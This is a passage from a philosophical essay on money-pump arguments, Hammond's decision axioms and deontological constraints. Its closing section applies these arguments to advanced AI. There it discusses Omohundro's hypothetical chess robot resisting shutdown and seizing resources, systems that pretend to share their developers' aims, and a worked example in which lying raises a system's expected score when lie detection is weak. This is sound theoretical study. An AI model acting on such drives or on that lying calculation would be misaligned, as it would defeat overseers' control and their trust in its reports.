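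Hammond knew that a theory of this kind would be difficult. He told Mongin that if we followed Machina or McClennen, we would have to worry about what had happened before every tree, and might need a richer set of consequences to cover resolutions that people had kept or abandoned. He meant this as a drawback of their views, but his own reply to the promise-keeper has it too.

### Broome on which differences count

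Broome proposed in 1991 that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that could give someone a rational ground for preferring one of them. Beckmann retells Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to hiking in the mountains, and hiking in the mountains to staying at home. These preferences look circular, but Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly if he could have gone to the mountains, and not if he could have gone to Rome. If this is a good reason, "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the mountains" are different outcomes, and his preferences are not circular.

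Under this principle, the path can't excuse every inconsistency. The patient who signs for the operation but chooses tablets after the scan would have to explain why relief is better when she chooses it later. If she just happens to feel that way, the two kinds of relief count as the same consequence and she breaks the axiom. Hammond wanted the debate to be about what is ethically relevant in this way.

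But the principle doesn't repair the proof. To find out how Maurice ranks his two ways of staying at home, Hammond would need to know what he does when they are his only options. Nobody can face this choice, because "home instead of Rome" is an option only if Rome was also available. Broome noticed that no choice could reveal this preference, and used this to argue that we can't tell whether someone's preferences are transitive without judging which of them are reasonable.

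We also need to decide which preferences are rational, and we can't use Hammond's axioms to do that if we are arguing for them. Beckmann considers a stricter principle, on which a reason doesn't count if it leads to circular choices when the options come one after another. He admits that this principle is paternalistic, and that it can't help us test whether people's preferences are transitive because it requires them to be.

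### Verbeek on fairness

Verbeek (2001), in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, argues that redescribing outcomes can't save the axioms when fairness matters. He uses a version of the mother's problem in which she can either give the treat to her daughter or toss a coin. If it lands heads, her son gets the treat. If it lands tails, her daughter has won, but the mother still has the treat and can give it to either child.

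If the end points record only who gets the treat, the mother would choose an even chance for each child from a list of options. But if the coin lands tails and she treats the choice as a new one, she may give the treat to her son, who would also have got it after heads. So she breaks the consequentialist axiom.

The obvious repair is to record at each end point whether the child won the treat fairly, but this makes the theory circular. After tails, the mother would then choose between "my daughter won it fairly" and "my son got it although he lost", and she would give it to her daughter. After heads, her son won fairly only if his sister would have got the treat after tails, which depends on what the mother would have done then. So we can't describe the end points until we know how she would behave, but Hammond's theory uses the end points to determine how she should behave.

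Verbeek concludes that the principles behind consequentialist choice are unacceptable as requirements of rationality because they exclude fairness, guilt, disappointment and regret from deliberation.

Beckmann replies that Verbeek draws the trees in the wrong order. He says we should start with the tree that shows what really happens, in which the mother gives the treat to one child or lets the coin decide, and describe its end points. The tree in which she chooses again after tails is then a different problem with different outcomes, so she doesn't have to choose the same way in both trees. In his view, it makes no sense to call the result fair in that second tree, because she, not the coin, decides the outcome after tails.

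This removes the contradiction, but only by excluding some trees as meaningless, which Hammond's unrestricted domain doesn't allow. It also excludes the more realistic tree. A mother who has just tossed a coin nearly always still has the treat in her hand, and most people would say she was fair if she gave it to the winner. Beckmann claims only to answer one of the charges against Hammond, and he goes on to raise the problem of the rectangular field himself.

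### What happens to the six agents

A richer domain of consequences helps the surgeon most. It is reasonable to care whether one has killed somebody, so Broome's principle allows the end points to include that fact. Having killed somebody also doesn't require a particular past. She could press a switch that has an even chance of killing someone, so the same consequence can occur in a flat tree. She therefore satisfies the axiom in the organ case and the drug case, and it still constrains her. The agent who would topple a closed suitcase to save two people, but not an open one, would kill somebody by toppling either one. To reconcile his choices with the axiom, we would have to record that he knew who was inside the open suitcase and explain why killing someone is worse when you know who it is.

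The promise-keeper also has a reason that Broome would accept. Once the end points record the broken promise, her choice on Saturday is no longer the same as that of a woman who promised nothing, so the promise-keeper satisfies consistency in subtrees. But Hammond's proof needs flat trees that can't exist in her case, so it doesn't show that she must maximize expected utility.

The engineer who puts safety before any amount of money violates only continuity, and adding more consequences to the domain would not change that if she kept her priorities.

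The agent with the 5 per cent limit is harder to reconcile with the axiom. She cares about how large a risk she took in a single choice, but the end points record whether she killed an innocent skier, not the size of that risk. To write the risk in, we would have to distinguish two outcomes in which both skiers turned out to be guilty, one where she ran a 7.84 per cent risk once and one where she ran a 4 per cent risk twice. Tarsney thinks this difference can decide whether an act is wrong. Someone who sees no reason to prefer either outcome will say, following Broome, that they are the same and that the agent breaks the axiom.

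No description of the end points, even one that includes names and dates, is enough to account for the woman who won't kill now to avoid killing later. Some consequentializers would give her a new ranking at each moment, with the killing she might do now at the bottom. This reproduces her verdicts but gives up the single choice function that the axiom requires. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues that even an agent-neutral theory can include constraints if it assesses outcomes from a first-person perspective. On this view, "I am killing someone" might matter in a way that "she kills someone on Monday" doesn't. But an end point in one of Hammond's trees must have the same consequence whichever node we look at it from.

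In the case of the costly rescue, we could record that you broke your promise and then did nothing. This wouldn't help with Horton's version, in which nobody has promised anything and it is permissible to save nobody or two people, but not only one. There we would have to record "saved one, when I could have saved two". Most people would agree that this is worse than saving one when that was all you could do, so the distinction passes Broome's test. But like Maurice's two ways of staying at home, this outcome requires another option to be available, so it can't appear in the smaller menus that the proof of transitivity uses. Verbeek's conclusion about fairness seems to apply here too. If we can make the axioms fit a reasonable moral view only by describing outcomes in ways that the axioms can't handle, we shouldn't call people irrational for breaking them.

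## What an agent who breaks the axiom can be made to lose

Hammond's theorem proves that people like the promise-keeper and the woman at the urn must break one of his conditions, but not that they lose anything by doing so. They can answer that they don't mind breaking it. A money pump is harder to dismiss, because it ends with the agent paying for something she could have kept for free.

*Money-Pump Arguments* begins with a professor negotiating with a dean in 1955. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each time he values the extra prestige more than the $500. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays $1,000 more. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the professor has his first offer back and has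 lost $60, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

Hammond's doubt about money pumps applies here, since a professor who has already handed over $60 may refuse to pay another $20 for a better title. The example also works only if he never looks ahead. If he knew that the dean would offer three changes and then stop, he would accept the first and refuse the second, since accepting the second would lead him back to where he started.

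Gustafsson repairs both faults with a different set of offers. The dean makes three, and the process ends as soon as the professor accepts one:

1. He pays $20 and keeps the full professorship.
2. He swaps it for the associate professorship.
3. He swaps it for the assistant professorship.

He would accept the third offer. At the second, he is therefore choosing between the associate and assistant professorships, and he would take the associate one. At the first, he is choosing between the full professorship less $20 and the associate professorship, so he pays the $20. If he had refused every offer, he would have kept the full professorship without paying. Since he pays only once, the argument doesn't have to assume that his ranking stays the same as he gets poorer. In a longer version, where he pays over a million dollars, Gustafsson does have to assume that adding the same small sum to every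 option doesn't change the professor's ranking.

### A small fee at the urn

We can build a similar scheme against the woman with Allais's preferences. She owns a ticket that pays nothing if she draws one of the 89 orange balls and gives her a 10/11 chance of $5 million if she draws one of the 11 white ones. A broker tells her that if the ball is white, he will offer her $1 million for the ticket before she learns whether it has won. He will agree not to make the offer if she pays him $100 now.

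Suppose again that before the draw she prefers to keep the ticket, but that after a white ball she would rather have the certain million, and that $100 is too little to change either preference.

| Agent | Before the draw | After a white ball | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses to pay | Sells the ticket | 11% chance of $1 million |
| Sophisticated | Pays $100 | Keeps the ticket | 10% chance of $5 million, less $100 |
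| Resolute | Refuses to pay | Refuses to sell | 10% chance of $5 million |

Only the sophisticated woman is a money pump in the strict sense. Whatever happens, she has $100 less than if she had ignored the broker, because she paid that much to protect herself from an offer she could have declined. The naive woman pays no fee but does worse on average, since her expected winnings fall from $500,000 to $110,000. Her loss isn't certain, though, because the ticket she sold for a million would have paid nothing one time in eleven. The resolute woman loses nothing, judged by the ranking she had before the draw.

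Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, traces the sophisticated woman's tree to Hammond's 1988 reply to Seidenfeld, where Hammond added an early choice to his usual tree for independence. Gustafsson then turned that early choice into a payment.

The broker has to know what she would want after a white ball, which Allais's preferences don't determine. If she would rather gamble, he can use a ticket that pays $1 million whatever the ball, and tell her that after a white ball he will offer to swap her million for the gamble. She would accept and so bring back the 1 per cent chance of nothing that she wanted to avoid, so she pays him not to make the offer. If she would be indifferent after a white ball, neither scheme is sure to work.

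### Adding a coin toss

Gustafsson's main argument against Allais's preferences also applies to the indifferent woman. A fair coin now decides which ticket she gets, and before she draws a ball, the broker offers to exchange it for another for a $200 fee.

- Heads: her ticket pays $1 million if the ball is white and nothing if it is orange. The broker offers one that pays out only through the gamble, if the ball is white.
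- Tails: her ticket gives her the gamble if the ball is white and $1 million if it is orange. The broker offers a certain $1 million.

These are the two pairs of lotteries in Allais's example, so she accepts both times. We can work out what each of her possible plans would give her over the whole tree:

| Plan | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both exchanges | 5% | 50% | 45% | None |
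| Accept both | 5% | 50% | 45% | $200 |
| Accept only after heads | 10% | 44.5% | 45.5% | $200 if heads |
| Accept only after tails | 0 | 55.5% | 44.5% | $200 if tails |

If she accepts both, she pays $200 for the chances she already had. The broker could also offer, before the toss, to leave her alone for $100. If she is sophisticated, she will pay, which makes this a money pump.

Gustafsson uses four premises to derive that her preferences are irrational. The first is that if you prefer one lottery to another, you still prefer it when each of its prizes is worse by some small enough amount. Without this premise, she might refuse to pay anything for the tickets she prefers.

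The second is a dominance principle. If we can pair every prize in one lottery with an equally likely but worse prize in another, the first lottery is better. Refusing both exchanges is therefore better than accepting both. The principle doesn't assume that Allais's preferences are irrational, because neither preference violates it. Buchak, who defends those preferences, accepts a stronger dominance principle.

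The third, the Principle of Prospect Guidance, applies at every point that the agent could reach. If she could follow either of two plans from that point, she would not follow the one whose lottery she likes less. So she must accept the exchange after heads and also after tails. But before the toss, it must not be true that she would accept it in both cases, so she can't satisfy all three demands.

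The fourth premise is that rational preferences do not force anyone to violate a requirement of rationality in any possible situation. Allais's preferences force such a violation here, so they are irrational.

The third premise takes the place of consistency in subtrees. It assumes that after heads, the woman compares the two tickets on offer without considering what tails would have brought, and ranks them as she would if someone had just offered her a choice between them. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the same idea is a separate premise, Decision-Tree Separability, according to which the rationality of an option can't depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach.

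Machina's agent rejects this. After heads, she still counts the chances that tails would have given her, so she compares the four plans in the table as wholes. She won't accept both exchanges, because refusing both gives the same chances without the fee, but she might choose any of the other three plans, depending on her tastes. Rabinowicz's wise chooser also avoids the loss. Her preferences adjust to her plan, so after heads she no longer prefers the broker's ticket. Both can accept that it would be foolish to pay $200 for nothing.

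Someone who values certainty for its own sake could object to the second premise instead. If she accepts both exchanges and the coin lands tails, she has a certain million from that moment, whereas if she refuses both she never has a certain million. But then the prizes in the table leave out something she cares about, which again raises the question of which differences count as consequences.

So the argument mostly affects the sophisticated woman, who already accepts consistency in subtrees. She could reply that she never chose the plan of accepting both, since she had nothing to decide before the toss and afterwards could only do what seemed best. The $100 offer before the toss helps Gustafsson because it gives her something to decide at the start, and she pays. The payment is sensible given what she expects herself to do later, and he thinks the fault lies in the preferences that make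 it so.

The four premises together don't imply all of expected utility theory. Suppose that outcomes can be good, neutral or cancelling, and that someone values a lottery at its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or at zero if the result is negative. She prefers a certain good outcome to a certain neutral one. If we mix each half and half with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures are worth zero to her, so she is indifferent between them. This violates independence, but her preferences never reverse, so neither the urn nor the coin can be used to exploit her. To rule out such preferences, Gustafsson has to assume that preferences are complete and transitive, and that improving a single outcome always improves a lottery. He admits these are notably stronger assumptions.

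### How a resolute agent keeps her money

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how a resolute agent avoids paying, and rejects them all. On the simplest, she sticks to her plan although she now prefers to abandon it. Gustafsson thinks this is plainly irrational, as long as her preferences take into account everything she cares about. McClennen defends sticking to the plan on pragmatic grounds, but this doesn't persuade Gustafsson, because by the time she prefers to abandon the plan, she is no longer choosing between having a plan and having none.

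On two other accounts, adopting the plan changes her, so that she either comes to prefer what she planned or becomes unable to do anything else. Gustafsson replies that adopting a plan is then a further option that should have its own branch in the tree. If this branch cost enough, she would reject it and be open to the pump again. The case only has to be possible, though it's hard to see how a broker could charge someone for making up her mind. He also thinks that if people have to change their preferences to escape money pumps, then money-pump arguments have succeeded.

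This last point is persuasive against an agent who drops her original preferences for good, but weaker against one who changes them only while a plan lasts. She returns to Allais's preferences afterwards and can use the same method with any later broker.

The next two accounts say that she cares about keeping to her plans, either because she has a second-order preference (one about how her other preferences guide her) or because she counts keeping to them as part of what happens to her. Gustafsson replies that merely having made a plan gives her no reason to keep it. Nor, he says, does hating to be pumped, since by then the loss is a sunk cost. On the sixth account, she follows her plan only when she doesn't prefer something else. This may help the student who couldn't rank medicine against music, but it doesn't help a woman who wants the million.

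These objections apply more to McClennen's agent than to the woman who promised Sam a ticket, because Sam's claim gives her a reason that outlasts her plan.

An online post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that the agents in these examples behave as if every choice were their last. The professor in the dean's office does, but Gustafsson himself finds that version unconvincing. His other agents know the whole decision tree in advance and can remember what they turned down. The argument assumes that they may not treat what they turned down as a reason, and Machina and McClennen reject that assumption.

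### Two dials that nobody may turn

A moral constraint can make an agent worse off even without a broker to exploit them, and it can also leave the people it is supposed to protect worse off. In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, Huemer (2009) imagines that Mary works in a prison where guards are unjustly torturing two men, whom we can call Adam and Bill, with electric currents. She can't stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. The first increases Adam's pain and reduces Bill's by twice as much. The second increases Bill's pain and reduces Adam's by twice as much.

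| | Adam's pain | Bill's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Before she does anything | 3 | 3 |
| After the first dial | 4 | 1 |
| After both dials | 2 | 2 |

Weak Deontology, as Huemer defines it, is the view that there is some way of harming people that is wrong even when it gives others a greater benefit of a similar kind. Unlike an absolute constraint, it allows exceptions when the stakes are enormous. On this view, it seems wrong for Mary to turn the first dial, because doing so uses Adam's extra pain as a means of helping Bill. Once she has turned it, turning the second also seems wrong, because Bill doesn't deserve any torture either. Yet if she turns both dials, both men suffer less.

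The argument uses two principles. The first is that if it is wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do another given that you do the first, then it is wrong to do both. The phrase "given that you do the first" is needed for cases like defusing a bomb by cutting two wires at once, where cutting either alone would set it off. Cutting the blue wire isn't wrong if you also cut the red one. The second principle is that whether some behaviour is permissible can't depend on whether we count it as one action or two. If Mary had a single dial that reduced both men's pain from 3 to 2, she ought to turn it, so it can't be wrong to get the same result with two dials.

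*The biggest problem with deontology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replaces the dials with two computer programs. The first steals $1 from one person and gives $2 to another, and the second does the same with the two people swapped. If you run both, each person is $1 better off.

In Hammond's terms, a constrained Mary breaks the consequentialist axiom if the end points record only how much pain each man suffers. She would turn the single dial but not the two separate dials, even though the outcome would be the same. An electrician could take advantage of this by offering to wire the two dials together for $100. She would pay, although she could have had the same result for free by turning both dials herself. But if the end points also record what she did to each man, the $100 buys her a way to help them without wronging either.

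Whether the payment is foolish therefore depends on whether turning both dials is wrong, and deontologists can argue in several ways that it isn't. One is to appeal to consent. Adam might agree to the first dial on condition that Mary also turns the second, and Bill might agree to the second if she also turns the first. This works if both men are reasonable and willing to bargain. But Huemer points out that Adam may be so indignant at being tortured that he will agree only to the second dial, which is best for him. Similarly, someone whom a mugger will either punch or shoot prefers the punch but doesn't consent to it. If Bill takes the same attitude as Adam, Mary has to leave them both at 3.

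They might say instead that neither man is harmed, because each ends up with less pain. Huemer replies with an example in which a prisoner's torture machine is breaking down and its current is falling. A sadist turns the current up a little, so that it falls more slowly. The prisoner's pain still decreases, but she has obviously harmed him. Calling the second dial compensation for Adam doesn't help either, because I can't steal $50 from someone else to pay you back for the $100 I stole from you.

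The most promising reply is that Mary may turn each dial because the two turns together benefit everyone they affect. Huemer tests this with a case in which Mary arrives to find Adam at 4, because another guard injured him, and Bill at 1. Only the second dial is available. Deontologists would say that she may not turn it, because that would hurt Bill in order to help Adam. But she would be in the same situation after turning the first dial herself. On this reply, if she had lost her memory, she would have to find out who hurt Adam before she knew whether she was allowed to help him, and Huemer finds this absurd.

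Huemer is appealing to consistency in subtrees. He assumes that what Mary may do to Bill depends on the two men's current situation, not on how they got there. A promise-keeper already rejects that assumption, so she needn't find the memory case absurd. Someone who forgets whether she made a promise also has to investigate before she knows what she may do.

But the deontologist still has to say why this particular past matters, and Huemer has a case that makes this harder. Mary turns only the first dial and leaves her job. Ten years later, in another prison, she finds the same two men in the same position and turns only the second. Both acts seem wrong, and Huemer asks why they should become right if only a second passes between them. A deontologist could answer that Mary's plan makes the difference. If she means from the start to turn both dials, neither man is simply being sacrificed for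 the other, whereas in the ten-year case she had no intention of ever helping Adam when she turned the first dial. On this answer, as in McClennen's theory, the reason for turning the second dial depends on an earlier intention, but here Adam's claim also supports that reason.

Tarsney could also deny Huemer's principle about counting actions, since his view of the skiers already implies that it can matter whether an agent makes one choice or two. He would then have to accept that Mary may turn the single dial but not either of the two separate dials. This is much less attractive than his view of the skiers, because judging each act separately lets the agent save more people in that case but would leave both men in more pain in this one.

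Huemer concludes that consequentialism offers the only natural way out, because it permits both turns. He admits that most people will find this uncomfortable and that he can do little to ease the worry about killing a healthy patient for organs. According to the blog post *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?*, Huemer is a deontologist and has no good solution.

### Paying the price of a constraint

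The surgeon who refuses to kill one patient for his organs loses five others. She knows this and thinks the constraint against killing matters more. It would be odd to say she has been exploited, because she got the outcome she thinks she ought to choose.

The engineer who ranks bridges by safety first is in a similar position. Her ranking breaks only continuity, and *Money-Pump Arguments* offers what Gustafsson calls almost a money pump against such rankings. Suppose her bridge has a one in a billion chance of killing someone, and a salesman offers to remove the risk for a million dollars. She would pay, and she would pay the same if the chance were one in a trillion, or any smaller number above zero. The salesman can therefore make it as likely as he wants, short of certainty, that the bridge would have been safe without the payment.

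She does get a lower risk, and she ranks that above any sum of money. As Gustafsson notes, Kowalczyk has shown that a ranking of this general kind can't lead to a sure loss. Gustafsson also concedes that someone who cares infinitely more about one thing than another may be right to behave this way. The salesman shows her how much her priority costs, which may persuade her to give it up, but she hasn't acted against it.

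Some critics argue that accepting a constraint leads to incoherence as well as large losses. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) considers a man who can prevent five murders only by killing a sixth person. If he kills her, one person dies if this prevents the murders and six die if it doesn't. The online post *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* argues that an ideal observer should prefer success to failure by more than the badness of one additional murder, since five lives depend on the result.

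This is hard to combine with a constraint if the observer may hope that the agent obeys it. She may then prefer that he does nothing and five people die. But if he murders one person and fails to save the five, the outcome is only one murder worse than if he does nothing. So if doing nothing is at least as good as success, failure is at most one murder worse than success, and the five lives seem to count for nothing.

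The surgeon can deny that what he must not do determines what other people may hope for. A bystander might hope that the surgeon kills one person and saves five, while agreeing that he must not. Sen wanted to keep the right and the good separate in this way. Hammond's theorem connects them only for the person choosing and doesn't cover what a bystander should prefer.

### Which losses are evidence of irrationality

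Losing money is, by itself, little evidence that an agent is irrational. A homeowner who insures her house expects to pay more in premiums than she will get back, yet she can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. A money pump is a problem for the agent because she gives up something she wants and gets nothing she prefers in return. Gustafsson uses money to make the exploitation vivid, but the dean could have demanded hours of committee work from the professor instead.

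The more serious charge is that the agent does worse by her own ranking. The sophisticated woman at the urn ends up with a ticket and $100 less, and she agrees that she would rather have had the ticket and the $100. She can't say, as the engineer can, that she paid for something more important. This is good evidence that something is wrong, though it doesn't show what she should change. She could give up Allais's preferences, or keep them and let her choices depend on the risks she has already run, as Machina's agent does.

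Critics have objected that people with sensible preferences also fail the test. Suppose someone keeps offering you a dollar, without end. You can stop whenever you like and keep what you have, but if you accept every offer, you have to return everything and pay a penalty. Each dollar seems worth taking, so a rational person seems bound to lose. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require you to accept every offer. If it did, you would know at the first offer that accepting leads to the penalty, and you would refuse.

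Mary's case is harder to classify. Her choice with the single dial shows that she prefers both men at 2 to both at 3, so she does worse by her own ranking when she refuses to touch the two dials. But if she thinks turning them would wrong both men, she has only given up something that matters less to her than not wronging them.

Her refusal is hard to defend because the constraint exists for the sake of the two men, and both would be better off if she ignored it. The surgeon doesn't have this problem, because the healthy patient has every reason to want the surgeon to keep to her constraint.

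### Who could collect

The broker at the urn has to know how the woman ranks the tickets before the draw, what she would want after a white ball, and how large a fee she would tolerate. He also needs a million dollars in case she refuses to pay him and draws a white ball, and she has to believe that he will make the offer. But he must not know anything about the draw that she doesn't. Anyone can lose money to someone who knows which ball will come out, so that kind of loss isn't evidence of irrationality. The argument also requires the woman to know the whole scheme in advance.

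Few real exploiters could meet these conditions. *Money-Pump Arguments* cites a finding by Arkes and colleagues (2016) that people don't let themselves be pumped continuously. Gustafsson's defense of money-pump arguments doesn't depend on money pumps being profitable in practice, and people who change their preferences after losing a few dollars seem to him to have learned the right lesson. His premise about invulnerability needs only a possible situation, however unlikely.

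This reply undermines the hope that the threat of loss would persuade people who aren't moved by axioms. If the woman will never meet the broker, she has no practical reason to change her preferences. The argument then works only if she accepts that a merely possible loss reveals a fault in them, and for that she needs the premise about ignoring what she can no longer reach. If she accepts that premise, Hammond's tree is enough to show that her choices in it can't match her choices from a list, and no one has to charge her a fee.

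Constrained agents may be easier to exploit in practice, because people often announce their constraints. To exploit Mary, the electrician only has to hear her say that she would never increase one prisoner's pain to reduce another's, and notice that there are two dials. He doesn't need to discover her preferences over lotteries.

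## Whether the argument reaches AI systems that follow rules

Few exploiters could ever run a money pump against a person, but AI safety researchers have used the threat of such losses to predict how very capable machines will behave. They argue that a capable system won't accept losses it could have avoided, so it will choose as if it were maximizing expected utility. They conclude that it will pursue outcomes in the way that critics of moral consequentialism fear, like a surgeon who would cut up one patient to save five.

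If this is right, we can't rely on AI systems that keep promises or refuse to harm people, because making them more capable would also make them drop their rules.

### The chess robot and the hospital budget

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk given the year before, Steve Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person drives in circles and never gets anywhere better by their own standards. Other people can profit from such preferences, so competition tends to eliminate them, as does evolution. But competitors only put pressure on weaknesses they are already exploiting. Omohundro expects that an AI system able to rewrite its own software will look for all its possible weaknesses and remove them, as long as this doesn't take too many resources. He takes the expected utility theorem to show that any agent who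 doesn't maximize expected utility can be exploited, so he concludes that self-improving systems will tend towards maximizing it.

He then imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is turned off, so it will try to prevent that. More computers and energy would let it play more chess, so it will try to get them without caring whom it hurts. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2007) calls these tendencies drives because they will be present in advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

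The online essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a loss that happens without anyone exploiting the agent. Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can pay $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 for a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down ten machines that the hospital could use, he saves one life with money that could have saved thirty. To avoid such mistakes, he has to choose as if he had put a single price on a life, even if he would be horrified to name one. The price is only approximate, because he may not have enough money left for the next good option.

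The essay treats Allais's preferences in the same way. Suppose a woman would rather have a certain $1 million than a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but would rather have a 45 per cent chance of $5 million than a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Someone is about to toss a coin. If it lands heads, she gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets whatever a switch is set to, which is currently the certain million. She pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble, because that gives her a 45 per cent chance of $5 million instead of a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The coin lands tails, and she pays another penny to move the switch back, though she could have had the same result for nothing by leaving it alone.

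Only a naive agent loses both pennies. A sophisticated agent knows that she would move the switch back, so she never touches it. A resolute agent pays one penny, gambles if the coin lands tails, and gets the chances she wanted. The essay presents its examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. Its conclusion about machines is also weaker than Omohundro's. The essay concludes only that if we can't see an advanced system undoing its own choices at a loss, by default it will look to us as if it at least approximately maximizes expected utility.

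This picture has influenced how researchers describe the dangers of AI. They worry, for example, that a system may only pretend to share its developers' aims, or that it may learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it later. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that researchers typically describe both problems as a mismatch between the utility function a system has learned and the one people intended. This description fits only systems that have a utility function.

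### Why a capable system might tolerate some losses

Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose a board of three can build a factory, open a laboratory or pay a dividend. Alice ranks them in that order. Bob puts the laboratory first, then the dividend, then the factory, and Carol puts the dividend first, then the factory, then the laboratory. Two of the three directors prefer the factory to the laboratory, two prefer the laboratory to the dividend, and two prefer the dividend to the factory. The board's preferences are therefore circular, and in principle someone could charge it a fee for each change of plan. Companies face fierce competition, yet their boards still vote this way. Either the weakness costs them very little or majority voting has advantages that outweigh it.

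One reason for the low cost is that there are much easier ways to take money from someone. Fraudsters lie to their victims, traders buy stock from people who know less about it, and governments make threats. All of these work on a victim who satisfies every axiom. An engineer with a month to make an AI system harder to exploit would probably spend it teaching the system to recognize false information.

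Coherence can also take a lot of computation. If Robert had thirty possible purchases and his budget didn't cover all of them, he would have to compare up to a billion combinations to be sure of saving the most lives. A more intelligent agent may find coherence harder, because it sees more differences between outcomes. Someone who distinguishes a treat a child won fairly from one she won unfairly has more preferences to reconcile than someone who sees only treats. Many animals seem to come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do.

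Omohundro's claim that a system will repair itself has a further problem. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To remove the cycle, it has to change one of these preferences, for instance by coming to prefer A to C. The repaired system would then pay to exchange C for A, but by the system's current ranking, it would be paying for something worse. Omohundro thinks systems will be very careful about changes that affect their goals, for this kind of reason. So it is not clear that this system would choose to repair itself.

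Some systems may not face the problem. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that the arguments apply only to creatures whose own choices might thwart their preferences. A program that translates documents may have no such preferences.

The best reply is to drop the claim that capable systems will avoid every possible loss and argue only that there is pressure in that direction. Developers train many systems by scoring their attempts at a task. A system that books a flight, cancels it and books it again wastes time and money, so training will make this behavior less likely, even if no one is trying to exploit the system. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to avoid losses that often come up in their work. It is a much weaker reason to expect them to avoid losses that occur only if someone designs a scheme around their preferences,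 since those losses would hardly ever lower their scores.

### Avoiding losses without maximizing expected utility

*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that we can't conclude that a system maximizes expected utility even if it avoids all losses of this kind. People often cite theorems to support this inference, but none of them states that an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy (one that some other strategy improves on) unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't mention losses.

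Losses don't appear in Hammond's theorem. To get from losses to the axioms, we need money-pump arguments, which depend on the premise that an agent ignores whatever it can no longer reach.

Defenders of the inference have replied that we can build the missing theorem from a money pump and the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. They use the money pump to argue that preferences must be complete, and Wald's theorem to get from there to expected utility. Roughly, Wald's theorem states that any rule for acting on observations either matches the choices of someone who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule or does worse than a rule that matches them. But the money pump against incomplete preferences fails if the agent never settles for less than it has already turned down. The student who can't rank medicine against music can follow this policy without ever acting against her preferences.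 Machina's agent and the resolute woman at the urn, who have Allais's preferences, also avoid sure losses. All three are counterexamples to the claim that anyone who avoids such losses maximizes expected utility.

These agents all let the past affect their choices, and a capable AI system might have good reasons to do the same. Suppose a system buys parts for a factory and promises a supplier that it will take the whole order. If it broke its promises whenever they became inconvenient, suppliers would stop dealing with it. We could describe its promise-keeping as a preference against broken promises, as Hammond would, but then we accept that an expected utility maximizer can keep promises for their own sake.

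A system's training also covers far fewer situations than Hammond's unrestricted domain. His result covers the system's whole ranking only if the system behaves consistently in the trees his proofs use, for any lotteries over the consequence domain. A system that books travel will meet thousands of trees about trains, hotels and delays, but it may never meet one in which it has to weigh a human life against a fare, let alone the same choice in two differently shaped trees. If it never made those choices in training, training can't have corrected inconsistencies between them.

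Where training does push a system towards expected utility, it does so for a different reason. Developers usually give each attempt a numerical score and adjust the system to raise its average score. Suppose the travel system scores 10 if the passenger arrives on time and 0 if she doesn't, and a slower route is sure to score 7. A fast route with an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time has an average score of 8, so training will favour it, even if most people would take the 7. If the training worked perfectly, the system would maximize its expected score in the situations it had met. It would do so because the developers chose to average the scores, not because of the axioms.

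The developers could also subtract 20 points whenever the system lies to an airline. A lie can gain at most 10 points, so the system would score best by being honest. It would then follow a rule while maximizing an expected score. But its honesty would depend on how well the developers could detect lies. If they noticed only one lie in four, the average penalty would be 5 points, and a lie that turned a missed flight into an on-time arrival would still raise the system's expected score.

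There are two good replies to the point about limited training. First, developers want systems that can handle unfamiliar problems, and a system that used a different method for each new problem would be bad at this, so a system's habits of choice will probably carry over to situations outside its training. Second, many of the trees in Hammond's proofs are quite ordinary.

Second, planning is much easier for an agent that satisfies consistency in subtrees, since it can work backwards instead of comparing complete plans. A system that plans long tasks therefore has a practical reason to ignore branches it can no longer reach. This is probably the strongest argument that capable systems will come close to Hammond's conditions. But a planner can work backwards and still keep its promises, as long as it includes them in its description of the current situation. So the argument supports the axioms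 for some choice of consequences, but doesn't establish which one.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

Suppose now that a system does maximize expected utility. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argues that this tells us nothing about what it will do. Take any agent, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action. We can define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

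The agent gets 1 at every step, and no other action would have scored higher, so it maximizes the sum of these utilities.

Suppose a toy car turns left whenever it hears a bell and otherwise goes straight. Turning left after a bell has a utility of 1, and so does going straight when there is no bell. The car maximizes its utility, but it won't stop anyone from taking out its battery. However, if it could save its battery by ignoring the bell once, it would lose one point and gain many more afterwards. To prevent this, we can set its utility to 0 at every step after it first departs from its usual behaviour.

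This problem arose for Hammond when each end point recorded the whole path that led to it, because even circular trades are then consistent with the axioms. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that travellers often make such trades. Someone who flies abroad and back pays for two flights and ends up where she started, but she has not been money-pumped, because she wanted the trip.

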